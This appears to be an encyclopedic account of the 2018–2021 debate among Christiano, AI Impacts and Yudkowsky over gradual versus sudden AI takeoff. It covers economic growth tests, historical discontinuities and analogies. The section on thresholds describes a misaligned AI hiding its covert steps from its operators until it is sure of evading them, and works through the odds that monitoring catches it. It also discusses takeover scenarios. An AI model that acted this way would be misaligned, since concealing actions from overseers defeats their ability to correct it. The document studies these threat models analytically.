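# Gradual or Sudden AI Takeoff: The Dispute among Alignment Researchers, 2018–2021

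## What the dispute was about and who took part

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, disagree about how abruptly AI will become powerful. On the gradual view, AI improves step by step, and systems that still fall short of humans in some respects transform the economy for several years before any system far exceeds human ability. On the sudden view, the world looks fairly ordinary until a system appears that is far more capable than all earlier ones. The best-known advocate of the sudden view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and AI Impacts, a small research group, each published a case for the gradual view. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of chatroom conversations in the autumn of 2021.

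Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to build better AI, which builds better AI again, and both thought it could end in catastrophe. They disagreed about what would happen before it. Christiano thought weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time superintelligence came, while Yudkowsky thought it mostly would not have. Christiano said outright in a 2018 essay that this was where they differed. Yudkowsky later criticized that passage in detail in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his running comments on the essay and of the live debate that followed.

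### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, which requires an AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it, including the accompanying changes in the world.

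In a continuous takeoff, each new system follows slightly weaker ones that had nearly as much effect. In a discontinuous takeoff, a system far outdoes its predecessors with little warning. The people in the dispute mostly call a continuous takeoff slow, soft or gradual, and a discontinuous one fast, hard, sudden or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) uses "foom" for AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

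"Slow" and "fast" are the most misleading of these labels, because they suggest a difference in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did sort takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be over within a few years, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale and extremely fast compared with any earlier economic change.

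A discontinuity is a jump above a past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures how far a single advance rises above the extended trend, expressed as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. On one long-running list of chess programs, for example, the best program's rating jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress. The method puts a number on suddenness, but that number depends on a judgment about how to extend the trend.

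### The argument before 2018

Yudkowsky was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that dates from 2000. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) calls it Yudkowsky's brainchild. In the scenario Yudkowsky had in mind, as Häggström describes it, people build an AI that is better than they are at most things, including building AIs. That AI builds a smarter one, and the process repeats until, within perhaps weeks or even hours, it produces a system that can take over the world.

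In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky debated this scenario with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve its other tools. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

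The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If any team could have taken over the world by improving the means of improvement, it should have been this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He argued that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would face the same problem.

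Yudkowsky answered that the comparison left out recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of improvement or changes its own structure. He gave this factor the most weight and thought it was a large part of why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not, since Engelbart's engineers had better tools but the same brains as before.

Neither persuaded the other, and they debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The book of the whole exchange is 730 pages long. Hanson remained unimpressed. In a passage on Luke Muehlhauser's website, he writes that the scenario of a lone AI's explosive growth "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

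*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI published, is Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his own side. He named the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI developer, human or machine, gains by putting thought into making better minds through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and whether each round of reinvestment yields more or less than the last. Yudkowsky reviewed the evidence people cite, including human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the record of chess programs, and found that the interpretation of each item was open to dispute. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves formally, so that everyone could see which assumptions history had already ruled out. Nobody had done so to his satisfaction by 2021, when he complained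 that Christiano's essay was shallow compared with the 2013 analysis.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider public. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, records that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book and that Musk donated $10 million for research on AI safety. In Bostrom's model of takeoff, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom argued that effort would rise once AI reached human level, because success attracts money, and would rise again past a "crossover" point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably stay level or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, and that a single project might gain enough of a lead to dominate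 the world.

Grace, who was running a reading group on the book, thought the argument was weak. To work out what crossover would require, she used Google as an example. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. A project has to supply far more of its own inputs than that before the feedback loop matters. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose sharply around 1980 and then fell, and found surprisingly little sign of this in the rate of technical progress. One industry is weak evidence about AI, but this was an early attempt to check a claim about takeoff against data, and AI Impacts later did so at greater length.

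### The dissent of February 2018

AI Impacts published its page on discontinuous progress on 23 February 2018. Its researchers had seen no argument that gave good reason to think a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where they are very rare, but they called the question open. The next day Grace (2018) announced the page in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. She was disappointed that the long argument about takeoff had changed hardly anyone's mind. She also thought she was probably missing something, since many people who had considered the question gave a sudden takeoff substantial probability.

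Christiano published his essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, on 24 February. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His essay proposed an economic test for a gradual takeoff, which was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He too asked the other side to explain itself better. He was not certain of his view, and gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Alexander, a blogger who had followed the 2008 debate as it happened, describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, though Christiano shared Hanson's conclusion more than his reasoning. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looked less and less likely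 as machine learning advanced, and Christiano thought many of Hanson's more detailed claims were wrong and irrelevant.

Christiano's dissent was harder to ignore than Hanson's, because Hanson doubted the scenario from outside the field, while Christiano worked on the same problem as Yudkowsky and took the danger seriously. Christiano wrote that AI developing better AI would lead to "runaway growth", and questioned only whether there would be a sudden leap. Much of the field's early thinking took that leap for granted, because Yudkowsky and then Bostrom had described the problem as one project building one decisive system, with an alignment method that had to be ready beforehand. If Christiano was right, a good deal of that planning was for the wrong situation. By 2020 some observers were saying that the basic assumptions behind the case for worrying about AI had changed. Sammy Martin (2020),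 in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, replied that the assumptions had survived, and that people had only become less confident of a discontinuous takeoff.

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky called this account of their disagreement disingenuous. He argued that it is true counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually put the large impacts later than he did, counting forward from 2021. He had a point, because the two men expected superintelligence at different times, so moving the impacts earlier or later would not turn one forecast into the other.

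### What hung on the answer

Alexander explains why the question matters in practice. If takeoff is gradual, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before it turns deadly. Researchers can test their safety methods on systems slightly below human level and see what goes wrong, and governments have time to get involved. If takeoff is sudden, transformative AI may arrive while the conventional view is still that it is thirty years away. Researchers would need to have worked out how to align it by then, without any trial and error on comparable systems.

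The two cases also differ in who ends up in charge. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. AI Impacts judged that such a lead arguably requires some large discontinuity, as does the idea of one all-important moment of deployment. Grace thought that somebody might take over the world without any sudden step, but that this was less likely. In a gradual takeoff, rivals have systems nearly as good as the leader's, and the outcome depends on the usual contest among states and companies. This doesn't guarantee safety, because, as Alexander pointed out, nobody can steer the whole process, while a sudden takeoff at least leaves one actor able to do everything right, if that actor is careful. He therefore advised that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should work on settling every technical detail in advance and the more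 they should work on being able to influence governments and companies.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether people would act on warnings about AI. Christiano supposed in his essay that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, a disaster that arrived in fairly predictable waves. He wrote that politicians had reacted in their own way and at their own pace, and that the measures people in his circle thought obvious never came up for discussion. His argument was about institutions, so it would apply even if AI progress were perfectly smooth.

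### Chronology

MIRI (2021) lists several participants in the 2021 conversations besides the two main disputants, including Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders; Richard Ngo, whose exchanges with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment opened the series; Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with biological brains to forecast when AGI would arrive; Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate; and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

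- **February 2018:** AI Impacts publishes its page on discontinuous progress on the 23rd. Christiano publishes *Takeoff Speeds* on the 24th.
- **April 2020:** AI Impacts publishes the results of its study of sudden jumps in the history of technology. According to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), contributors had worked on the project from at least 2015 to 2019.
- **2020 and 2021:** Researchers survey their colleagues in alignment about how they expect AI risk to unfold.
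- **September to November 2021:** Yudkowsky comments on Christiano's essay on 14 September, and the two begin their live debate. They continue with Cotra from 20 to 24 September, and conclude between 19 October and 27 November with near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence.
- **February 2022:** Christiano and Yudkowsky state the terms of a bet on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

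## The case for continuous takeoff: the essays of February 2018

Christiano and AI Impacts both started from how technology ordinarily develops and asked why AI should be an exception. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) based its case on two claims. The first is that somebody will have a slightly worse AGI before anybody has an incredibly intelligent one, because it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. The second is that the slightly worse system would have nearly as large an effect, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims hold, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the incredibly intelligent one arrives.

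The first claim is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the second, which is not true of everything people build. A bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river, for example, is no use for crossing it. Christiano expected the claim to hold for AI because developers will be trying to make their systems useful. They trade off qualities such as speed, cost and generality against one another, and the best achievable combination improves a little at a time. If a partial version can do valuable work, someone will find that version and sell it.

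In a short note accompanying the essay, Christiano wrote that this basic argument had "a great historical track record", with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, nuclear reactions typically have about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and there is a gap of three orders of magnitude between the most energy-dense chemical store and the least energy-dense nuclear one. No material fills that gap, so nobody could have built a bomb halfway between the two kinds. Christiano said that arguments for a sudden leap in AI would largely persuade him if they were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a leap, but he had not found any that were.

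### Why a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner

The claim that a slow takeoff brings larger effects sooner makes sense if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. In a fast takeoff, as Christiano described it, world economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In a slow takeoff, growth stays at 30% for a while or passes through it slowly enough for people to notice. Three years before superintelligence, the economy therefore looks normal in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one it is already growing faster than it ever has. As the previous section noted, Yudkowsky objected that the two camps do not expect the same date.

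Some readers had associated slow takeoff with the idea that existing institutions would cope, and one wrote that the essay had shown how much change the gradual view involves. Christiano imagined people planning for AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He took little comfort from this, because the obvious changes would come only a few years before the danger. He warned that people could easily fail to respond in time unless they prepared.

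### The growth test

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He applied the same ratio to other intervals, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Doubling in *n* years takes growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

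| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (about today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles, provided the economy does not shrink.

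Suppose growth runs at 3% for a long time, jumps to 50% for a single year and then reaches 100%. Over the four years before the last jump, output grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.5, or about 1.64. This is less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast despite its visible intermediate stage. With two years at 50%, the factor is about 2.39 and the takeoff counts as slow. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He thought that "merely very powerful" AI might bring growth of around 50%, and that growth would then probably take years, rather than months or decades, to reach 100%.

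The world economy has never grown by 19% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) brings up the test while discussing automated manufacturing, and estimates from current rates of building factories and robots that output could double every few years or even months. That estimate covers only part of the economy, and the paper puts industry, including mining and construction, at around a quarter of world output. For total output to double in four years while the rest of the economy stayed the same size, industry would have to grow fivefold, or by about 50% a year.

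Christiano chose the four-to-one ratio because he believed that no past acceleration in economic growth had exceeded it. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, examined a long series of world output estimates and found two exceptions, both from around the time of the agricultural revolution. A third case came close, as output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and then declined for a time. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the precedents, though he suspected that later revisions to the figures would make the exceptions less pronounced. The concession is small because the figures for early history depend on population estimates and on the assumption that output per person hardly changed.

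He gave a fast takeoff, as defined by this test, about a one in three chance, but put only 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky described. A takeoff can count as fast under the test without resembling Yudkowsky's scenario, so the two men differed less on this test than their rhetoric suggested.

The test also differs from Bostrom's classification of takeoffs by duration, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the two can give different results if capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Researchers came to dispute whether output was the right thing to measure. The same review separates Christiano's position from the view that bottlenecks will limit how fast AI can improve. Christiano expected dramatic acceleration, and claimed only that AI would speed up AI research slightly before it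 did so modestly, and modestly before dramatically.

### Christiano's replies to the arguments for a leap

Christiano spent most of the essay answering arguments for a discontinuity. He thought the best of them was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, but still considered it weak because evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. He answered the argument from self-improvement by saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. His other answers vary widely in how much reasoning they contain.

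One argument for a sudden takeoff is that AGI might emerge by accident from work aimed at something else. In that case, nobody would have been investing in the intermediate versions, and their usefulness could change abruptly. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, but in his accompanying note he offered no more support for this forecast than "I don't believe it". Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from a project that was deliberately trying to build it, so the two did not disagree on this point.

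Another argument holds that AI will stay weak until someone finds a missing insight, the "secret sauce" of AGI. Christiano came closer to an argument here. Technologies that depend on such an insight seemed to him historically uncommon, and he thought existing applications of AI, which he took as the closest analogy to AGI, had depended relatively little on key insights. Apart from the other arguments, he saw no reason to expect AGI to depend on one more than other technologies do. But this only describes what usually happens, without identifying anything about intelligence that rules out a secret sauce, and in the note he replies only by asking "why?".

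He did ask the other side for standard examples. Readers suggested looking at algorithms, where a new idea can change how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, and one gave the example of fast matrix multiplication. This is a poor example because Strassen's algorithm, the classic shortcut, was slower than the textbook method for every matrix anyone could multiply in the 1970s, and decades later it is still faster only for unusually large ones. There may still be good examples, and Yudkowsky gave his own list in 2021.

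Christiano gave more reasoning in his reply about universality. He called an AI universal if, given enough time, it would go on learning by itself until it reached an arbitrarily high level of ability. He thought designers would try to make each system as useful as they could. If universality is very valuable, they will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, and the first universal systems will be poor ones. He therefore rejected the natural picture of a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks every year until it reaches zero, at which point the AI crosses the threshold and takes off.

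This works only if designers know how to make the trade. Readers objected that universality was still mysterious, so designers could not have achieved it even by spending more money or accepting a slower system. Christiano thought researchers in 2018 could already have built universal AIs, but had not done so because the AIs would have been extremely slow and no better at anything people wanted. He said the case for this was too complicated to set out in the essay and that his conclusion did not rest on it. The essay therefore gives no argument for the premise that answers the objection.

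Christiano offered no counterargument to the suggestion that understanding "clicks", so that a system goes from grasping very little to grasping nearly everything. He wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it. That is honest, but it gives people who find the idea intuitive no reason to change their minds. One such reader, who identified strongly with the experience of things clicking, had expected a more convincing case and came away less inclined to believe in a continuous takeoff.

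The argument from deployment lag is that companies need time to absorb new technology. If AI improves faster than they can absorb it, weaker systems will hardly get used, and the effects of several generations may arrive together. Christiano replied that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so AI in between will take an intermediate length of time. This reply applies his basic argument to deployment time, and it assumes that deployment times shrink smoothly. Readers also pointed out that a developer who releases an intermediate system gives up some secrecy, which makes early deployment less attractive than the essay suggests.

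A jump could also come from the difference in computation between training a large model and running it. Training takes far more, so whoever finishes training a powerful model can immediately run a great many copies. Christiano answered that if a project can raise enough money to train an AGI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AGI that could merely transform the world. Its owner would have enjoyed six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, sooner, to gain a large military advantage, and used it to seize what the later project was building.

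In this reply, competition for profit and power explains why the intermediate systems would exist, not just why they could. But this works only if half the money buys something transformative. Anyone who believes in a threshold will say that half the money might buy very little, so the reply strengthens the basic argument only for people who already accept that effects grow smoothly with spending.

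The last argument is about removing the final human from a process. Suppose software finishes its share of a job in one hour and a person then needs nine. Automating the person's share suddenly makes the whole job ten times as fast. Christiano answered that by the time humans leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly and will not be a sharp bottleneck. That is plausible where a firm can accept somewhat worse work in exchange for speed, because it would have cut the human share earlier, but less plausible where the result is unusable below a fixed standard of quality. AI Impacts conceded one such case, in which a human driver cannot benefit from the quick reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

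Christiano then considered whether many weak arguments might add up to a strong one. He thought they did not, because each factor was consistent with continuous change and with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. But a fact can be consistent with two hypotheses and still be more likely under one of them, and several such facts do add up. One reader who had discussed the essay in a group thought the arguments combined in this way, pushing someone who already expected a fairly fast takeoff towards expecting a very fast one. Christiano suspected that his list omitted the real reasons for the opposing view or stated them poorly.

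### The AI Impacts list

AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion more systematically. Its researchers first considered how often technologies in general make large discontinuous jumps, setting aside anything specific to AGI, and judged that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are very rare. They then went through eleven arguments that AGI is special, gave counterarguments to each and, for most of them, said what evidence would change their minds. Several of the arguments overlap with Christiano's, including the comparison with other hominids and the intelligence explosion.

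The base rate covers only measures that people care about and that already have a history. The number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, for example, could surge if a rich person took an interest, but that would not be evidence about technology. The researchers also exclude the first appearance of a new kind of thing, because going from zero roller coasters to one would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of roller coasters.

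That exclusion leaves room for an argument AI Impacts calls "starting high". AGI would be the first of its kind, so it might start at a high level on some measure that nobody had tracked before. AI Impacts replied that if the new ability mattered, some broader measure would jump with it. The first aeroplane was about forty feet wide and had no narrower predecessors, but nobody cared about the width of aeroplanes. By contrast, it is hard to imagine an AI suddenly having a trait that could revolutionise the economy without a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit.

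According to the "payoff thresholds" argument, the value of a technology may jump even if technical progress is smooth. For example, slightly better boats make no difference until one of them can reach the next island. AI Impacts gave a reason to expect the reverse, using an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If existing guns manage 100, manufacturers will put effort into the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Its arrival is then a jump in bullet speed but not in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

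The researchers called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know the threshold exists and roughly where it is. A laboratory that does not know which improvement will make its AI far more valuable cannot bid up the cost of that improvement in advance.

A related argument places the threshold at human ability, because an AI slightly worse than people might earn little while one slightly better might earn a great deal. AI Impacts answered that there is no single threshold, since people differ widely in skill and how machines compare with them varies by task. Its researchers would reconsider if evidence showed a very narrow human range on some dimension of ability that matters almost everywhere.

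They were more dismissive of the idea that cheap copying would make the arrival of AGI sudden, which they thought rested on a confusion. All software is cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that happened for some other reason, but they could not see how it would create one. Similarly, they argued that if adding hardware brings outsized gains, developers will not wait until the end to add it, so AI at any given level will already be using a great deal of it.

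The "one algorithm" argument, the counterpart of Christiano's secret sauce, holds that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in one or two steps, each a large advance. AI Impacts replied that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Its researchers would have found the argument compelling if they had both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

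The researchers said least about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself several board games. Some people regarded it as a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system. The researchers had not investigated this, or looked closely for jumps elsewhere in recent AI. If they found a substantial jump on a measure that people had been working to improve, they would expect more of them near AGI. They would also take it as a sign that the popular expectation of a sudden leap was well founded, even if nobody had explained why. The lack of close research on recent AI is a sizeable gap in a page about AI, and it means that the low estimate came mostly from evidence about other technologies.

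Since none of the eleven arguments persuaded the researchers, their conclusion depends on whether the base rate is the right starting point. At the time, they had verified only around five large discontinuities and were still looking for more. Grace said she wanted the evidence in writing because much of it existed only in personal conversations. She invited readers to send in arguments she had missed or write them up as guest posts.

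### The first reactions

Yudkowsky's first comments on the page were short and partly appreciative. He wrote that it raised the level of the debate by a lot, but complained that he couldn't tell what kind of argument AI Impacts was making. It might be using past rates of progress as evidence about how effort turns into results, which would bear on AI. Or it might simply be placing AI in a class with other technologies and demanding heavy proof from anyone who disagreed. The distinction is fair, and much of the page looks like the second kind of argument, although the gun example is clearly the first.

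Soares doubted that "discontinuity" was the right word for the disagreement. He said that different groups build systems in different ways, and that some systems improve very steeply when they first start working, as Google's search engine did between not working and working a little. A new system of this kind might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, but he did not claim that a single system's abilities must jump during training. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it, and that a jump during one system's training mattered only if it led to that. By this definition, the steeply improving system Soares described would count as a discontinuity, and the open question was how likely anyone was to build one.

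Some readers moved towards the gradual view, several of them because of the point about chimpanzees. One alignment researcher began to assume continuous takeoff in most of their work because they had no model of their own that predicted anything else. More than a year after the essays appeared, readers were still asking where the rebuttals were. MIRI's staff replied that they had not had time to write one, and that nobody should take their silence for agreement.

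## The case for discontinuous takeoff: Yudkowsky's reply of 2021

On 14 September 2021, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky gave his long-awaited rebuttal of *Takeoff speeds*, going through it passage by passage. He debated Christiano the same night and added a long comment the next day. The transcript, *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, contains a substantial case for discontinuous takeoff, though it is bitter in places and Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer had the energy for calm arguments.

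Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was about the structure of Christiano's essay. Christiano takes the arguments for a sudden leap one at a time, finds each of them weak, and concludes that progress will probably be smooth. This works only if smooth progress is the right default, which Yudkowsky thought Christiano had never shown. Somebody could write a "mirror-universe essay" that assumes a sudden takeoff by default, shows that each argument for a gradual one might fail, and concludes that takeoff will probably be sudden. Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano named no specific technologies that had progressed smoothly, so readers had no examples to check.

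This complaint is partly fair. Christiano gave a reason to expect smooth progress, based on the trade-offs that developers make, but he offered few examples. The complaint applies less to AI Impacts, which argued from a base rate. The complaint also only shifts the burden of proof. To establish that a sudden takeoff was likely, Yudkowsky had to show where Christiano's reasoning fails.

### The 95% argument

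Yudkowsky called Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect "a massively invalid reasoning step". The ideas in a system determine its abilities, and its abilities determine its effect on the world, but neither relationship has to be proportional. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. An AI with 95% of the ability need not have even 10% of the effect.

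Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and has a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. The atomic pile built in Chicago in 1942 was almost critical an hour before it became the first to reach criticality, but at that stage it was useless as a source of power.

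The examples only partly support the case for sudden change. Book Stacks Unlimited sold books online before Amazon did but was never worth close to a tenth as much, so having the ideas early was indeed not enough. However, Amazon's rise shows one company taking most of a market, not a sudden change. Its sales grew over decades, and it did not make an annual profit until 2003.

Bitcoin had forerunners that never got beyond a proposal, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But e-gold, a digital currency run by a single company, handled more than $2 billion a year at its peak in 2006. Bitcoin started in 2009 with hardly any users, and in 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small compared with AI even in 2021.

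The Flyer and the pile did cross real thresholds, although the Wrights' 1902 glider had flown more than 600 feet and the Flyer's best powered flight was 852. Neither machine was useful at first. The brothers needed almost two more years to build an aeroplane that could stay up for half an hour, and the pile produced only half a watt when it first ran, two and a half years before the first bomb. Bitcoin, the Flyer and the pile changed very little when they first worked, and their effects grew as people improved or adopted them.

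Christiano made a similar point about AI that night. He thought the important question was whether people build the first working version before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and he expected them to build it somewhat before. He said he had no strong view about how much of the technology a precursor would contain. His claim was about performance. He argued that if a system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier, and would have been the one to take off. So when Yudkowsky counts insights, he is arguing against something Christiano didn't need to defend.

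Yudkowsky's better answer is that a working AI can grow much faster than an aeroplane industry. Once a design works, its makers can make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors, and he supposed that it might run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a brain. If that is right, the first version could stay weak for only a very short time. This argument is about how quickly AI improves after it first works, and the historical examples don't bear on that much.

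Yudkowsky offered his scenarios as counterexamples, to show that a precursor can have nearly all of its successor's technology but little of its effect, and he warned readers not to assume he was counting on any one of them. One good counterexample is enough to show that this can happen. But Christiano was talking about what usually happens, and a list of striking cases can't show how common they are. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thought both men had slipped into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with a better one. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradict one another, and had then gone back to using them.

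### Thresholds in the world

Even if an AI's abilities rise smoothly, the way it uses them may change suddenly. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of the meaning of what it does, it will do nothing, to avoid being caught. It will act when it is very certain that it can hide everything, so the operators would see no small rebellion before the large one.

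Suppose a plan takes 100 covert steps. If the operators have a 5% chance of noticing each step, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the chance per step is 0.1%, they miss all of them with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. An AI that improves steadily at hiding its actions would go from almost certain failure to probable success within a fairly narrow range of skill, and its best policy would switch from waiting to acting somewhere in that range.

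Yudkowsky thought the people in charge of an AI might hold back for similar reasons. Suppose it can design molecular machinery, impressive but not good enough to protect the world from other AIs. Demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention and solve nothing, so its operators keep quiet and continue working. He also expected people to misread partial warnings. An early AI that has half understood its situation will avoid some behavior its operators would object to, and they will mostly congratulate themselves on how good it is. He saw regulation as another such threshold, since it can keep a useful AI off the market without stopping a dangerous one.

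This is a stronger argument than the list of inventions, because it doesn't require any jump in the technology. Alexander noted that deception and regulation could keep moderate progress from showing up in the economy even if Christiano were right about the underlying curve. But the argument depends on the AI judging its own chances well. An AI that is 95% competent at hiding may be somewhat overconfident, and with many systems in use, the rashest ones would get caught first, which would give people warning even if the careful ones stayed hidden. The argument also applies only to AIs that already have something to hide.

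### Smooth steps and sudden results

Yudkowsky wrote that some part of the process behind a sudden takeoff will always turn out to have been continuous. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, somebody will be able to look back over its development and find earlier systems that pointed towards it. But he added that the effects on people may be discontinuous anyway.

Yudkowsky used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. No news story one tenth as large had appeared a year earlier. He allowed that there might have been some lesser precedent, and a bomb at the World Trade Center had killed six people in 1993. But the world's response to that bombing, compared with its response in 2001, was far smaller than the difference in scale would suggest.

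Alexander gives a numerical version. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but nobody can measure it directly. A minor journal publishes a paper about progress on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Once people know what to measure, they find the rate of progress was the same in both years.

In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky accepted that smooth trends of this kind might exist all the way to the end of the world. He argued that people who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could use these trends to predict every jump, because they would know where on each trend a new ability appears. Nobody on Earth knows this, so the trends give little warning. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict things people do care about, such as which jobs AI would do and what customers would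 pay for it. If these were the wrong measures, he said, Yudkowsky should name better ones.

A smooth curve on an obscure technical measure is poor evidence for a gradual takeoff. But if revenue, usefulness and the range of jobs AI can do all rise smoothly too, it is hard to say what could still jump suddenly, other than the last step to an AI that can take over. Yudkowsky expected a jump there because of his views on where inventions come from and on the nature of intelligence.

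### Secrets and crowded fields

In his comment of 15 September, Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who calls something a secret if people could find it out but few have. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture requires a world without such secrets, where everyone with money knows which line of research leads to AGI and how profitable it will be, and is already investing in it. Otherwise, he thought, somebody could get a sudden leap by putting $1 billion of computing power into the right approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it.

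Yudkowsky could imagine, and had set fiction in, a world where investors would have built vaccine factories before a pandemic because they had worked out what fast vaccines would be worth. In the real world, he wrote, important inventions often come from areas with too little investment for projects to overlap. The Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of what people were spending on better ways to travel, and the first atomic pile was peripheral to military research as a whole. Even if AI attracted a trillion dollars, the system that matters might be an odd prototype, with most of that money spent on other projects.

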